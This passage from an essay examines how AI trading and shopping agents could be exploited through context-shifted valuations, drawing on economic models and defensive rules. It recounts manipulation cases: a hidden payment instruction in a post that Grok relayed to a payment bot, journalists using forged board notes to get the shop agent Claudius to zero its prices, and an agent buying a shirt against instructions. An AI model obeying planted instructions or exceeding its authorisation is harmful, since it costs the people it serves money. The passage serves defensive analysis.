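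Without time-separability, a consumer might have a reason to waste wealth. Selden and Wei repeat an example from Yariv and Laibson in which she cares on day one only about consumption on day three, but on day two will maximise ln(*c*₁ + *αc*₂ + *c*₃) + *c*₂. Let *α* be ½ and let each unit of consumption cost 1. If she consumes nothing on day one, she will spend all her wealth on day two if she has one unit left, but save it all for day three if she has only half a unit. So if she starts with one unit, she does best on day one to throw half of it away.

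Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the consumer does not end up with less of everything. If Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, she again trades until she has 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six, but by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off not trading. Similarly, an agent that swaps a principal's stock at fair prices whenever its context changes may lose no money but still hold the wrong stock when the principal needs it.

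No trader in Yariv and Laibson's model sets the consumer's context. An example from Laibson's lecture shows why this matters. Someone who thinks eating an apple will save his life may value one at $10 million, but he still pays the ordinary price because many farms sell apples. If he thinks only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge him far more. A counterparty that controls an agent's context might be able to create the second belief, and so give itself a monopoly even in a market with many sellers.

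### Fees can deter a trader and still cost the agent money

The 2004 version of Yariv and Laibson's paper adds transaction costs. Consumers can then plausibly lose money through a series of trades, but only if they mispredict their own behaviour. Transaction costs deter a counterparty that runs a loop of trades for profit, but in a competitive market the agent can lose money just by paying the fees, even if nobody profits from the loop.

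Suppose the item trades at 95 and the agent pays a fee of 1 on each trade. In the first context, it pays 96, including the fee, for something it values at 100. In the second, it receives 94 after the fee for something it values at 90, so it has lost 2 over the two trades. With a fee of 4, it pays 99 and receives 91, so it loses 8, as much per item as the company's copies lost to a counterparty. The trades stop only if the fee is above 5. An agent that knew it would soon sell the item would not have bought it at any of these fees.

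Foresight also protects Laibson's consumer from traders who have no competitors. If she knows how she will choose on day two, she keeps her 3, 2 and 1. Each of these traders makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so none can extract a fee by announcing a long list of later offers, as the trader in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump does.

### When sellers choose the frame

Spiegler's example of the bar chart shows how competition can stop sellers from manipulating a frame. Each of two sellers shows his price on a chart and chooses where the axis starts. If both choose the same starting point *f*, the buyer adopts it. If they choose different ones, the buyer notices the trick and imagines an axis that starts at zero. The smallest difference that buyers notice varies evenly between 0 and *k*, as a share of the chart's height. Buyers who notice the difference choose the cheaper seller, and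 the rest choose at random. For small price differences, seller *i*'s share of the market is therefore

½[1 + (*pⱼ* − *pᵢ*)/(*k*(1 − *f*))].

Each seller gains customers only at the other's expense. If a manipulated axis helped one seller, the other could cancel the effect by starting its own axis at zero. In the only equilibrium, both start their axes at zero. A monopolist whose buyer had an outside option would manipulate the axis, exaggerating the difference between its offer and that option if its offer was better and shrinking the difference if it was worse.

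But prices stay higher than they need to be. Production is free in this example, so each seller maximises his price times his share. With the axis at zero, a seller's best price is ½(*k* + *pⱼ*), where *pⱼ* is his rival's price, so both charge *k*, which is 0.40 here. If a regulator made both sellers start their axes at *f* = 0.15, buyers would notice smaller differences, and the price would fall to *k*(1 − *f*), or 0.34.

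The sellers' restraint depends on the buyer seeing through conflicting frames. In another of Spiegler's examples, a borrower compares loans whose interest rates are either fixed or linked to inflation. He judges both loans in the terms of the offer he reads first, so he regards that kind of loan as safe. If he would pay *c* to avoid uncertainty about inflation, lenders charge an expected real rate between *c*/2 and 3*c*/2. If borrowers always thought in real terms, competition would drive that rate to zero. An AI agent could easily resemble the borrower who relies on the first offer, since several models in Microsoft's simulated marketplace almost always accepted the first offer they received.

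Competition works better against hidden product attributes than in the chart example. In Spiegler's version, buyers stay uninformed about an attribute only if both sellers hide it. Either seller can reveal it, and buyers then compare the products' full quality and reliably choose the better one. Sellers therefore earn no profit in equilibrium, even if both still hide the attribute. In the chart example, buyers still missed small price differences when a seller restored the default frame, so both sellers kept a profit.

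A seller may be able to reveal a trick but have no reason to. Laibson illustrates this with a bank account, using a model he developed with Xavier Gabaix. Suppose the account costs the bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers pay $40 in fees they did not foresee, and the other half avoid the fees through effort that costs them $10. Competition pushes the price down to $80, because fees bring in an average of $20 per customer. A rival then explains the fees to everyone and offers an account without them for $100. Customers who understand the explanation do better to stay with the first bank and avoid its fees, at a total cost of $90, so the rival gains no business.

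Making offers easier to compare can raise prices. *Framing Competition* (Piccione and Spiegler, 2009) models two sellers who each choose a price and a format for presenting it. The product costs nothing to make, and the buyer will pay up to 1. He starts with a random seller and switches to a cheaper rival only if he can compare their formats. There are two basic formats and four complex ones, and each complex format is comparable only with itself and one basic format. If the buyer cannot compare the basic formats with each other, the expected price is 1/2. If he can, it rises to 2/3, because sellers with high prices can no longer avoid comparison as easily by using the basic formats, so they switch to the complex ones. If he could compare every pair of formats, the price would fall to zero. An agent that can convert only some kinds of price to a common unit may therefore be no better protected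 than one that can convert none.

### Losses that survive competition

Adding sellers may do little to help an agent whose valuations vary at random. Laibson describes a model of identical sellers in which buyers misjudge each offer by a random amount and choose the one that looks best. Sellers can then charge more than their costs, because each seller sells mostly to buyers whose errors favour it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, going from ten sellers to a million reduces this markup by only about 68%. If the errors were uniformly distributed, the same increase would cut it by a factor of 100,000.

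Auctions on eBay also show that buyers can overpay when they have many alternatives. In an experiment by Hossain and Morgan that Laibson cites, sellers took in $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14, including shipping, when they charged $3.99 for it. Bidders lowered their bids by only $1.39 to offset the charge.

Buyers can lose even when sellers make no profit. In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka describe loans that are cheap for borrowers who repay early and expensive for those who delay. Borrowers who overestimate their self-control expect to repay early, so they borrow too much and then delay. Lenders compete away their profit by offering better terms at the start, but this does not correct the borrowers' mistake.

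The same chapter explains how sellers might keep a profit despite competition. Suppose an ordinary customer's hidden fees bring a bank $80 more than the account costs to run. Competition should push the bank to pay new customers up to $80. But a large payment would attract people who want only the cash and will avoid the fees. If enough people do this, no bank will offer a large payment, and each bank will keep some of its profit from ordinary customers.

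Competition among buyers can make matters worse. *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (Antler and Spiegler, 2025) models a market with more buyers than products, where hidden charges depend on circumstances that some buyers overlook. Suppose, to simplify, that the charges are 10 half the time and 30 the other half. A buyer who overlooks the difference always expects 20, which is right on average. But better-informed buyers outbid him when the charges are 10, so he buys when they are 30 and overpays by 10. An agent could therefore pass a test of its average estimates and still overpay on most of what it buys.

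Rubinstein and Spiegler found that a market operating over time can still exploit buyers, through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Their buyers look at one person who already bought a lottery ticket, and buy one if that person did well. Suppose a ticket gains its holder $1 nine times in ten and loses $20 otherwise. It loses $1.10 on average, but nine in ten of these buyers would accept it. This result is compatible with Yariv and Laibson's theorem, which assumes that consumers know future prices, because these buyers don't know what the asset will sell for.

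### How to tell whether competition protects an agent

A rival can undercut a seller only if the agent judges both offers in the same context. Suppose the agent values an item at 100 when it reads one seller's page, but at 90 when it reads a rival's. It will accept the first seller's price of 99 and reject the rival's price of 96. Designers can check for this by giving the agent offers for identical items, each in its seller's own wording, and counting how often it buys the cheapest.

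The designers also need to know whether one platform controls what the agent sees. If it does, sellers may compete for the platform's favour instead of the agent's business. Suppose the top position lets a seller charge 100 for an item that costs the seller 95. Rival sellers will bid up to 5 per sale for that position. If bidding reaches 5, the winning seller makes no profit, but the agent still pays 100 and the platform keeps the 5. Ten sellers on one platform may protect the agent less than two sellers it can reach independently.

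Finally, the designers should ask whether a rival would gain by exposing a trick. The rival gains if the agent then buys from it, but not if the agent uses the information to get a better deal from the original seller, as the bank's customers did. The rival also gains less if the agent forgets the explanation at the end of each session, because the rival then has to explain the trick again every time.

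## Judge how exposed agents now in use are

Most of the agents described above traded in simulations. As of late 2026, people and firms also trust AI agents with real goods and money. A counterparty can easily meet the first three conditions for a loop with nearly all of these agents, because language models' choices shift with wording and order, counterparties write much of what the agents read, and a new message or product description costs very little. The agents differ mainly on the fourth condition, which is whether they can sell in one context what they bought in another.

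### Shopping assistants

A shopping assistant finds products for one person, and some can also pay for them, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. In tests such as ABxLab, a single sentence was often enough to change which product an agent chose, so sellers can easily make these assistants overpay. But an assistant that can only buy cannot sell the goods back for less.

New payment schemes also limit what an agent can buy. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two modes. In the first, the user sees and approves the final order. In the second, the user signs limits in advance and the agent buys while the user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request for two concert tickets near the main stage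 for no more than $1,000. Ordinary program code, not a language model, must check the order against the limits. An agent may not use the same signed limits for a second order unless it has received a rejection of the first.

A rival scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, works in a similar way. Its document *Delegate payment* describes payment tokens that each work for one merchant, one checkout session and one payment, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout uses this protocol, but according to the software vendor Descope, OpenAI has recently moved towards sending users to the merchant's own site to pay.

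These rules cap the loss on a single purchase, but they don't test whether the price is good. If a user allows up to $100 for shoes that cost $80 elsewhere, an order for $99 passes every check. A user who approves the order in person may not catch the problem either, because the final order doesn't show the offers the agent passed over.

Returns are the most likely way to take a shopping assistant round a loop. For example, a shop that charges a restocking fee might persuade the assistant to return goods and then buy them again. Under either payment scheme, the second purchase needs a new permission, so a user who grants each one personally has a chance to notice. Other shops rely on a standing permission. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that a user may have granted this permission weeks earlier, and that it can let an agent check out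 today even if the current instruction is only to search.

### Agents that bargain for people and firms

Most online shops have fixed prices, but Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* lists markets where people still bargain, including second-hand sites, wholesale, freight and corporate procurement. The best evidence on how agents bargain over real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents with instructions based on their answers then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

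Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees later exchanged their goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Participants did worse with Haiku. Across the 782 deals in all four runs, sellers with Opus got an average of $2.68 more for the same item than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. The average differences may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

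The participants didn't seem to notice. They ranked the results of all four runs before Anthropic told them which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help. People who did so sold for more, but almost entirely because they had also set higher asking prices.

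If the two price effects add up, a dealer represented by Opus could buy an item from one Haiku agent, resell it to another and make about $5.13, without changing anyone's context. The two Haiku agents act for different people, one of whom wants the item more than the other, so this isn't a money pump. Someone who has just sold a broken bike is unlikely to want it back at a higher price. A firm whose agents both buy and sell the same goods is more exposed.

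In a Visa survey cited in PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 53% of US business decision-makers said they would let AI agents negotiate prices with other AI agents. Budget is one context that firms using such agents should test. In a study by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, users with high budgets paid about 10% more for the same products than users with low ones. The buying agents also revealed their budgets when sellers asked, despite instructions not to. The study used models that are now old, but a firm can repeat the test on its own agent by changing only the budget.

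### Agents that run a shop

An agent that runs a shop meets the fourth condition more easily, because it has to both buy and sell. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat.

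Customers talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold some at a loss.

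The cube trades come close to a money pump. Each time Claudius bought a cube and sold it at a loss, the shop ended up with the same goods as before and less money. But no counterparty was running a loop, because the wholesaler and the customers were separate parties making ordinary trades. Two parties working together could do this on purpose. If a wholesaler sells the shop a cube for $100, and an accomplice buys it for $80 and returns it to the wholesaler, the pair make $20 and can start again.

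Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to research costs and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

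The newer agents could still be drawn into risky bets. An engineer asked for a contract locking in the January price of onions. One supplier was charging $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, so the agents proposed $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds. If onions cost more in January, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. If the engineer had then persuaded the agents that onions would cost $0.80 and signed the opposite contract at that price, the two contracts together would have paid the engineer $60 whatever the January price, which is a Dutch book across two contexts. Nobody tried this, and the agents dropped the first contract when a colleague told them that US law bans onion futures.

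Other employees tried to buy gold bars from the shop below the market price. Anyone who succeeded could have resold the gold elsewhere at a profit, without needing a second context. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase, which was one safeguard against a repeated loop.

Anthropic later let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the shop. PYMNTS reports that nearly 70 journalists took part and twice got Claudius to cut all its prices to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots", and the second time, they showed it forged notes from a board meeting. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

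### Assistants that can only make concessions

A customer-service assistant may be able to grant discounts, refunds or store credit even if it buys nothing. Claudius is the best evidence on these assistants too, because its customers won concessions with chat messages alone.

A customer whom the assistant turns down can start a new conversation, just as a seller can keep opening sessions until a buying agent overpays. If the assistant grants a $20 credit in one conversation out of ten, a customer who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one credit.

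Concessions can also form a loop if the assistant refunds the list price. A customer could use a 25% discount code to buy a $20 item for $15, then return it for $20. The shop would get the item back but lose $5. Capping refunds at the price paid would prevent this, provided the assistant can look up that price.

### Trading agents with their own wallets

An agent that trades cryptocurrency can buy and sell the same token many times a day, so it fully meets the fourth condition. If it also reads public posts, any stranger can write part of its context for free. Competition keeps the agent's losses small on a widely traded token, as long as the agent checks the market price. It has less protection with an obscure token, where the counterparty may be the only one willing to trade. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much these agents' valuations differ between contexts.

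The two large losses reported in 2026 had other causes. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash describes an agent with a social media account and a wallet containing $50,000. A stranger had created a token in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply. The agent's session then crashed, and a new session read the old conversations. It picked up the habit of sending small gifts to people who asked for money, but did not learn about the tokens already in the wallet. When someone asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought about $300 worth of the token. It then mistook all the tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought and sent them all, worth roughly $450,000.

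The other loss was a theft in May 2026, when an attacker took tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the AI model on the social network X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), the attacker hid a payment instruction in a public post, and Grok repeated it in plain English in its reply. A separate payment bot treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker tokens worth between $155,000 and $200,000. The bot's developer said 80% of the funds came back. He also said an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent attacks like this, but a rewrite had left out the block. Neither program had to misjudge what the tokens were worth, so consistent preferences would not have prevented the theft.

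### No documented loop so far

None of these losses came from a counterparty that took an agent round a loop of trades, and no such case involving a deployed AI agent is known. The Grok case was theft by planted instructions. Claudius's discounts and the poor prices that Haiku accepted were many separate bad trades. The $450,000 transfer was a gift that was far larger than the agent intended.

Anthropic describes an agent's purchase of a snowboard in Project Deal as a duplicate, so the employee it represented had not sold the first snowboard and ended up with two identical ones. The purchase looked like a loop in one report because PYMNTS wrote that the agent "bought back" a snowboard its owner already had.

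The lack of reported loops is only weak evidence that agents would resist them. Few agents in use today are free to both buy and sell the same goods, so counterparties have had few chances to try one.

Victims might also not notice. In an example in Fortune, a user tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the three. Similarly, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A loop would be harder to trace than the shirt purchase, because it involves several trades, possibly in different sessions, and the principal may have authorised every one of them. Banks have warned about other risks from these agents,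 involving fraud, privacy and payments (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*).

The losses that became public were large or happened in front of an audience. A loop that takes $5 a round from a firm's purchasing budget is much less likely to make the news. If victims noticed and reported one loop in twenty, ten separate loops would have a 60% chance of producing no reports.

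Finally, sellers may not bother with loops because a single overpayment is easier and pays well. If one favourable sentence let a seller charge a thousand agents $122 instead of $100, as the headphone tests suggest it might with GPT-4o, the seller would make an extra $22,000 without buying anything back. In that case, the lack of loops would be weak evidence of how an agent would respond to one.

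### Exposure by type of agent

| Type of agent | Do its valuations differ between contexts? | Who can change the context? | Is switching cheap? | Can it sell back what it bought? | Likeliest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant | Probably, since its choices shift in tests | Sellers and platforms | Yes | Rarely, except through returns | Overpayment |
| Purchasing or negotiating agent | Probably, including between models and budgets | The other side, through its messages | Yes | Only if the firm also sells the same goods | Poor prices that nobody notices |
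| Agent that runs a shop | Yes, customers talked its prices down | Customers and suppliers | Yes | Yes, though a person may have to approve purchases | Discounts and sales below cost |
| Trading agent with a wallet | Unknown | Anyone, if it reads public posts | Yes, apart from trading fees | Yes | Theft or a mistaken transfer |
| Assistant that only makes concessions | Probably, judging by the shop | Customers | Yes, a new chat is enough | No, but it may refund more than the customer paid | Repeated concessions |

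An agent can move to a different row even if its model stays the same. If a user lets a shopping assistant sell unwanted purchases on a second-hand site, the assistant gains the one ability that most shopping assistants lack, and a counterparty could then try to lead it through a loop of trades. The owner should recheck the four conditions whenever the agent gets a new permission.

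## Choose rules that stop a loop of trades

An owner whose agent meets all four conditions can leave the agent's preferences as they are and restrict its trading instead. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) showed that this is possible in principle. The paper used two properties to test whether the threat of money pumps justifies the standard assumptions about consistent behaviour. Roughly speaking, behaviour is invulnerable to money pumps if no series of offers can leave the agent with the same goods and less money. It is maximally opportunist if the agent never passes up a gain it could have without giving anything up. An agent that refuses every trade is invulnerable, but it misses every gain. Cubitt and Sugden proved that behaviour can have both properties and satisfy none of the standard assumptions. To derive a single consistent ranking from maximal opportunism, they had to add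 two conditions.

The agent that values an item at 100 in one context and 90 in another could trade on its current valuation but refuse any trade that would return it to goods it held before with less money. It would then buy the item for 99 and refuse to sell it for 91. Nobody could pump this agent, but it would still be inconsistent, because at a price of 95 it would buy in one context and sell in the other.

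### Share a record of trades

The agent can follow this rule only if it has a record of its trades. Before selling an item, it looks up what it paid, and before buying one, it looks up what it last sold that item for. It refuses any trade that would complete a loop at a loss. The counterparty can still change the agent's valuation, but the fourth condition no longer holds, because the agent will not sell an item back for less than it paid.

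The owner has to decide which purchase to compare with each sale. Suppose a firm holds 900 items that it bought years ago for 50 each. A counterparty sells it another 100 at 99, which raises the average cost to 54.90. An agent that compares sales only with the average will then sell 100 items back at 91, and the firm loses 800. Comparing sales only with the latest purchase also fails, since the counterparty could first sell the agent one extra item at 90, which would make 91 look profitable. The agent should match sales with recent purchases item by item.

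A rule against selling below the purchase price is expensive when prices really fall. If the agent paid 99 and refuses to sell at 60, it loses another 20 per item when the market price drops to 40. The owner can allow an exception when an independent source confirms the fall, but then the counterparty has a reason to fake the confirmation.

A record of trades fails if sessions do not share it. None of the company's copies had both bought and sold, so each copy's own record would have shown no loop. A loop through several goods can also do harm before it is complete. If Mr. S. refuses only the bribe that would complete his loop, he has already paid $50 and holds the full professorship, which he likes less than the assistant job he started with.

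### Cap spending and reversals

A spending limit caps the loss without preventing it. With a limit of 990 a week, the company's copies would lose at most 80 a week, which is still 4,160 a year. A seller of worthless goods could take the whole 990 every week.

A limit on how many items the agent may sell back can do more, because it makes switching costs matter again. With switches at 50 each and a trading fee of 1 per item, a loop is profitable only with at least 13 items, so a limit of 12 would remove the profit. But a limit of 12 a day would not, since the counterparty could sell the agent 84 items in one context over a week, switch, and buy them back over the next week for a profit of 572. And if a switch costs only 2, even a loop with one item is profitable.

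The owner can enforce such limits in ordinary program code, as the new payment schemes do, so a counterparty cannot talk the agent out of them. But the agent then misses good offers that arrive after it reaches a limit. A limit on reversals also blocks honest returns of faulty goods unless a person handles those separately.

### Demand a margin on every trade

A margin leaves the agent free to reverse its trades but removes the counterparty's profit from the valuation gap. A margin of half the gap is always enough, which here is 5 per item. If the agent demanded 5 per trade whatever the quantity, it would still lose 90 on a loop with ten items.

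This protection also makes the agent refuse some honest offers. Suppose the gains on honest offers are spread evenly from 0 to 20. With a margin of 5, the agent refuses 25% of them. It loses only 6.25% of the total gain, because the refused offers have an average gain of 2.5, compared with 10 for all offers. In general, if gains are spread evenly from 0 to *G*, an agent with a margin of *m* refuses a share *m*/*G* of the offers and loses a share (*m*/*G*)² of the total gain. An agent that makes small gains on each trade, such as one that resells goods, would lose a much larger share with the same margin.

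| Margin | Offers refused, gains from 0 to 20 | Total gain lost, gains from 0 to 20 | Offers refused, gains from 0 to 8 | Total gain lost, gains from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 20% | 4% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 6.25% | 62.5% | 39.1% |
| 8 | 40% | 16% | 100% | 100% |

If the agent receives 1,000 honest offers a year with gains from 0 to 20, a margin of 5 costs the principal about 625. A counterparty that takes the whole gap on ten items costs the principal 100 per round, so the margin is worth its cost if it prevents at least seven rounds a year. If nobody would have tried a loop, the margin's only benefit is preventing any overpayments.

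These figures assume the agent judges each gain correctly, but an agent with a valuation gap does not. Suppose the item's true value is 95, and half the honest offers to sell it to the agent arrive in each context. In the context where the agent values the item at 100, the margin cancels the overvaluation of 5, so the agent refuses no honest offer. In the other context, it undervalues the item by 5 and also demands a margin of 5, so it refuses every offer with a true gain below 10. Those offers account for 25% of the gain in that context, or 12.5% across both. Without a margin the agent would lose about 3.1%, so the margin adds about 9.4 percentage points to the loss.

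A margin also fails if the designers underestimate the gap. If untested wording widens the gap to 16, an agent with a margin of 5 can lose 6 per item each round.

The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects to the assumption, common in philosophers' money pump arguments, that some payment is always small enough for the agent to accept. A trader could instead charge $1 with a very low probability, but would need a physical way to produce that probability. An agent with a margin doesn't need the objection to hold, because it refuses any swap whose gain is below the margin, however small the fee.

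### Ignore unsolicited offers

An agent can trade only when its principal needs something, and only with parties it has approached itself. It then ignores unsolicited offers, as Loomes and colleagues think people do, and the counterparty loses control over when the agent trades and in what order. The rule also protects against the demand for an upfront fee that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz described, since an agent that ignores both the demand and every later offer keeps what it has without paying. A record of trades would not help there, because the agent pays the fee before it has made any trades.

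An agent that follows the rule gives up the good deals that arrive uninvited. If one in ten good deals arrives this way, and these are as valuable as the rest, the agent loses 10% of its gains. An agent that runs a shop cannot follow the rule, because its job is to respond to customers who approach it. The rule also doesn't prevent overpayment, because sellers still write the pages that the agent finds when it searches. A counterparty that controls the search results could arrange to be the buyer the agent finds when it decides to sell.

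### Fix a plan and keep to it

The owner can also settle a plan before any offers arrive and have the agent keep to it. Philosophers call this resolute choice. For example, a firm might decide that its agents will buy up to 50 items at no more than 95 each and sell none until the end of the month. A change of context may then alter what the agents think an item is worth, but they will still not sell before the month ends.

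The drawback is that the agents ignore real news as well as frames. If a customer cancels on Wednesday and the firm no longer needs the items, the agents buy them anyway. The agents also repeat any mistake that context caused when someone wrote the plan. If a supplier's brochure leads the firm to set the limit at 99 for items worth 95, the agents can overpay by 200 on the 50 items. A session that has not read the plan will not follow it.

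In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers six ways of being resolute and rejects all of them as defences of inconsistent preferences. He calls it irrational for an agent to stick to a plan while preferring to deviate, because the agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, the agent escapes only by giving up the preferences it was supposed to defend, which he counts as a success for the money-pump argument. An owner can accept both points, because the agent's preference at that moment may come entirely from the counterparty's wording, and the owner wants to save money rather than defend the preference.

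The agent might instead become unable to deviate from its plan. Gustafsson replies that someone who has made a plan can still break it. A device that prevented this would add an option to the original problem, and the trader could design a problem in which using it costs too much. For software, such a device is often cheap because the owner can withhold permission to sell. The owner can judge whether it costs too much by comparing the cost with the expected loss.

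Two other versions give the agent a preference for sticking to its plans, either as a preference about its preferences or as part of how it describes each outcome. Gustafsson answers that any such preference belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, and that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the original reasons for it no longer apply. This is a good objection to following the plan after the customer cancels. It is weaker when only the wording of an offer has changed, because the original reasons still apply.

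Rabinowicz agrees in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. However, he argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately, not to the whole series. Even if he is right, the agent's owner bears the losses from the whole series.

### Does a record tie the agent to a dead past?

Gustafsson similarly criticizes agents that refuse a trade just to avoid being pumped. An agent that turns down 91 for an item it values at 90, because it once paid 99, is basing its choice on a sunk cost. His arguments rule this out by assuming that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this seems to give the agent no memory, when an agent that remembers could consider the whole series of offers.

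The objection shows how an agent could escape the loop, but not why it should care about the past. One reason is that the earlier price is evidence of what the item is worth. Another is that the counterparty may come back. The agent gives up 1, by its present valuation, if it refuses 91, but if it accepts, it will lose 8 in every round the counterparty runs. A counterparty that expects a refusal has little reason to start. Gustafsson is right when neither reason applies, as after a real fall in price.

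### Rules for options the agent cannot rank

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Such an agent can follow some rules without ever acting against its preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between them would prefer the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but someone who cannot compare them might still not prefer it. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, had already connected incomplete preferences with rational but intransitive choices.

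Suppose an agent cannot rank an item against any sum between 90 and 100. It might sell the item for 92 and later buy it back for 98, losing 6, although neither trade goes against its preferences. Under Thornley's rule, which prevents this, the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. When the agent sold the item, it turned down keeping it. Buying it back for 98 would leave the agent with the same item and 6 less money, which it likes less, so it refuses.

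Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it takes its own later choices into account. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could force it to act against a preference only if it preferred Y to Z but had to take Z because Y was worse than X. But then, because its preferences are transitive, Z would also be worse than X. The agent would have foreseen that turning down X could lead only to something worse, and would have taken X.

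One of Gustafsson's six ways of being resolute is similar, in that the agent keeps to a plan unless it prefers to deviate. He objects that it isn't irrational for an agent with no preference either way to deviate. He may be right, but an owner can still build in the rule, which leaves the agent no worse off by its own preferences and saves the owner 6.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) extends the approach to uncertain outcomes. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. An opportunistic agent also avoids taking sure losses or passing up sure gains when its preferences permit but don't compel it to do so. Petersen's agent finds the plans that are acceptable from its current position, then drops any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. This agent is unexploitable and opportunistic, even under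 uncertainty, if it plans by predicting its own later choices and its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

Thornley and Petersen were interested in AI systems with no preference about when people shut them down. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic argues that once an agent picks a plan and follows it, it behaves as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen replies that the agent might pick differently if it faced the same options again. The dispute matters for shutdown, but an owner worried about loops can use the rule whoever is right.

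A bigger problem for a trading agent is that it may not foresee which offers will come later. Suppose it turns down 98 for a crate of fruit, expecting other offers, and the only later offer is 91. Selling for 91 is worse than the 98 it turned down, and so is letting the fruit rot. Thornley's rule forbids both, so the agent needs an exception that lets it take the better of the two.

These proofs also do not cover an agent with a valuation gap. In one context it strictly prefers the item to 99 in cash, and in the other it strictly prefers 91 in cash to the item. Since it always prefers 99 to 91, its preferences form a cycle. Thornley's rule would still stop the loop, but only by making the agent refuse an offer it prefers to accept, so Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice would apply again.

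The designers can avoid this by counting a preference only if it holds in every context, as Bernheim and Rangel did for planners. The agent then wants to buy at 90 or less and to sell at 100 or more, and cannot rank the item against the sums in between. If it refuses every trade at those sums, it behaves exactly like an agent that values the item at 95 in every context and has a margin of 5. If it accepts some of them, it can use Thornley's rule to avoid loops. Either way, it has to know how it would value the item in other contexts.

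### Can someone pump an agent that dislikes unknown odds?

Some owners may want an agent that pays less for a bet when it does not know the odds. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that such an agent will give up something it could have kept for free, and get nothing in return. The trader in their argument changes what the agent knows instead of how an offer looks.

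Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball from each. The agent values a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red at $50 for the first urn and $40 for the second, and it values tickets on black the same way. It is about to learn whether the two balls match.

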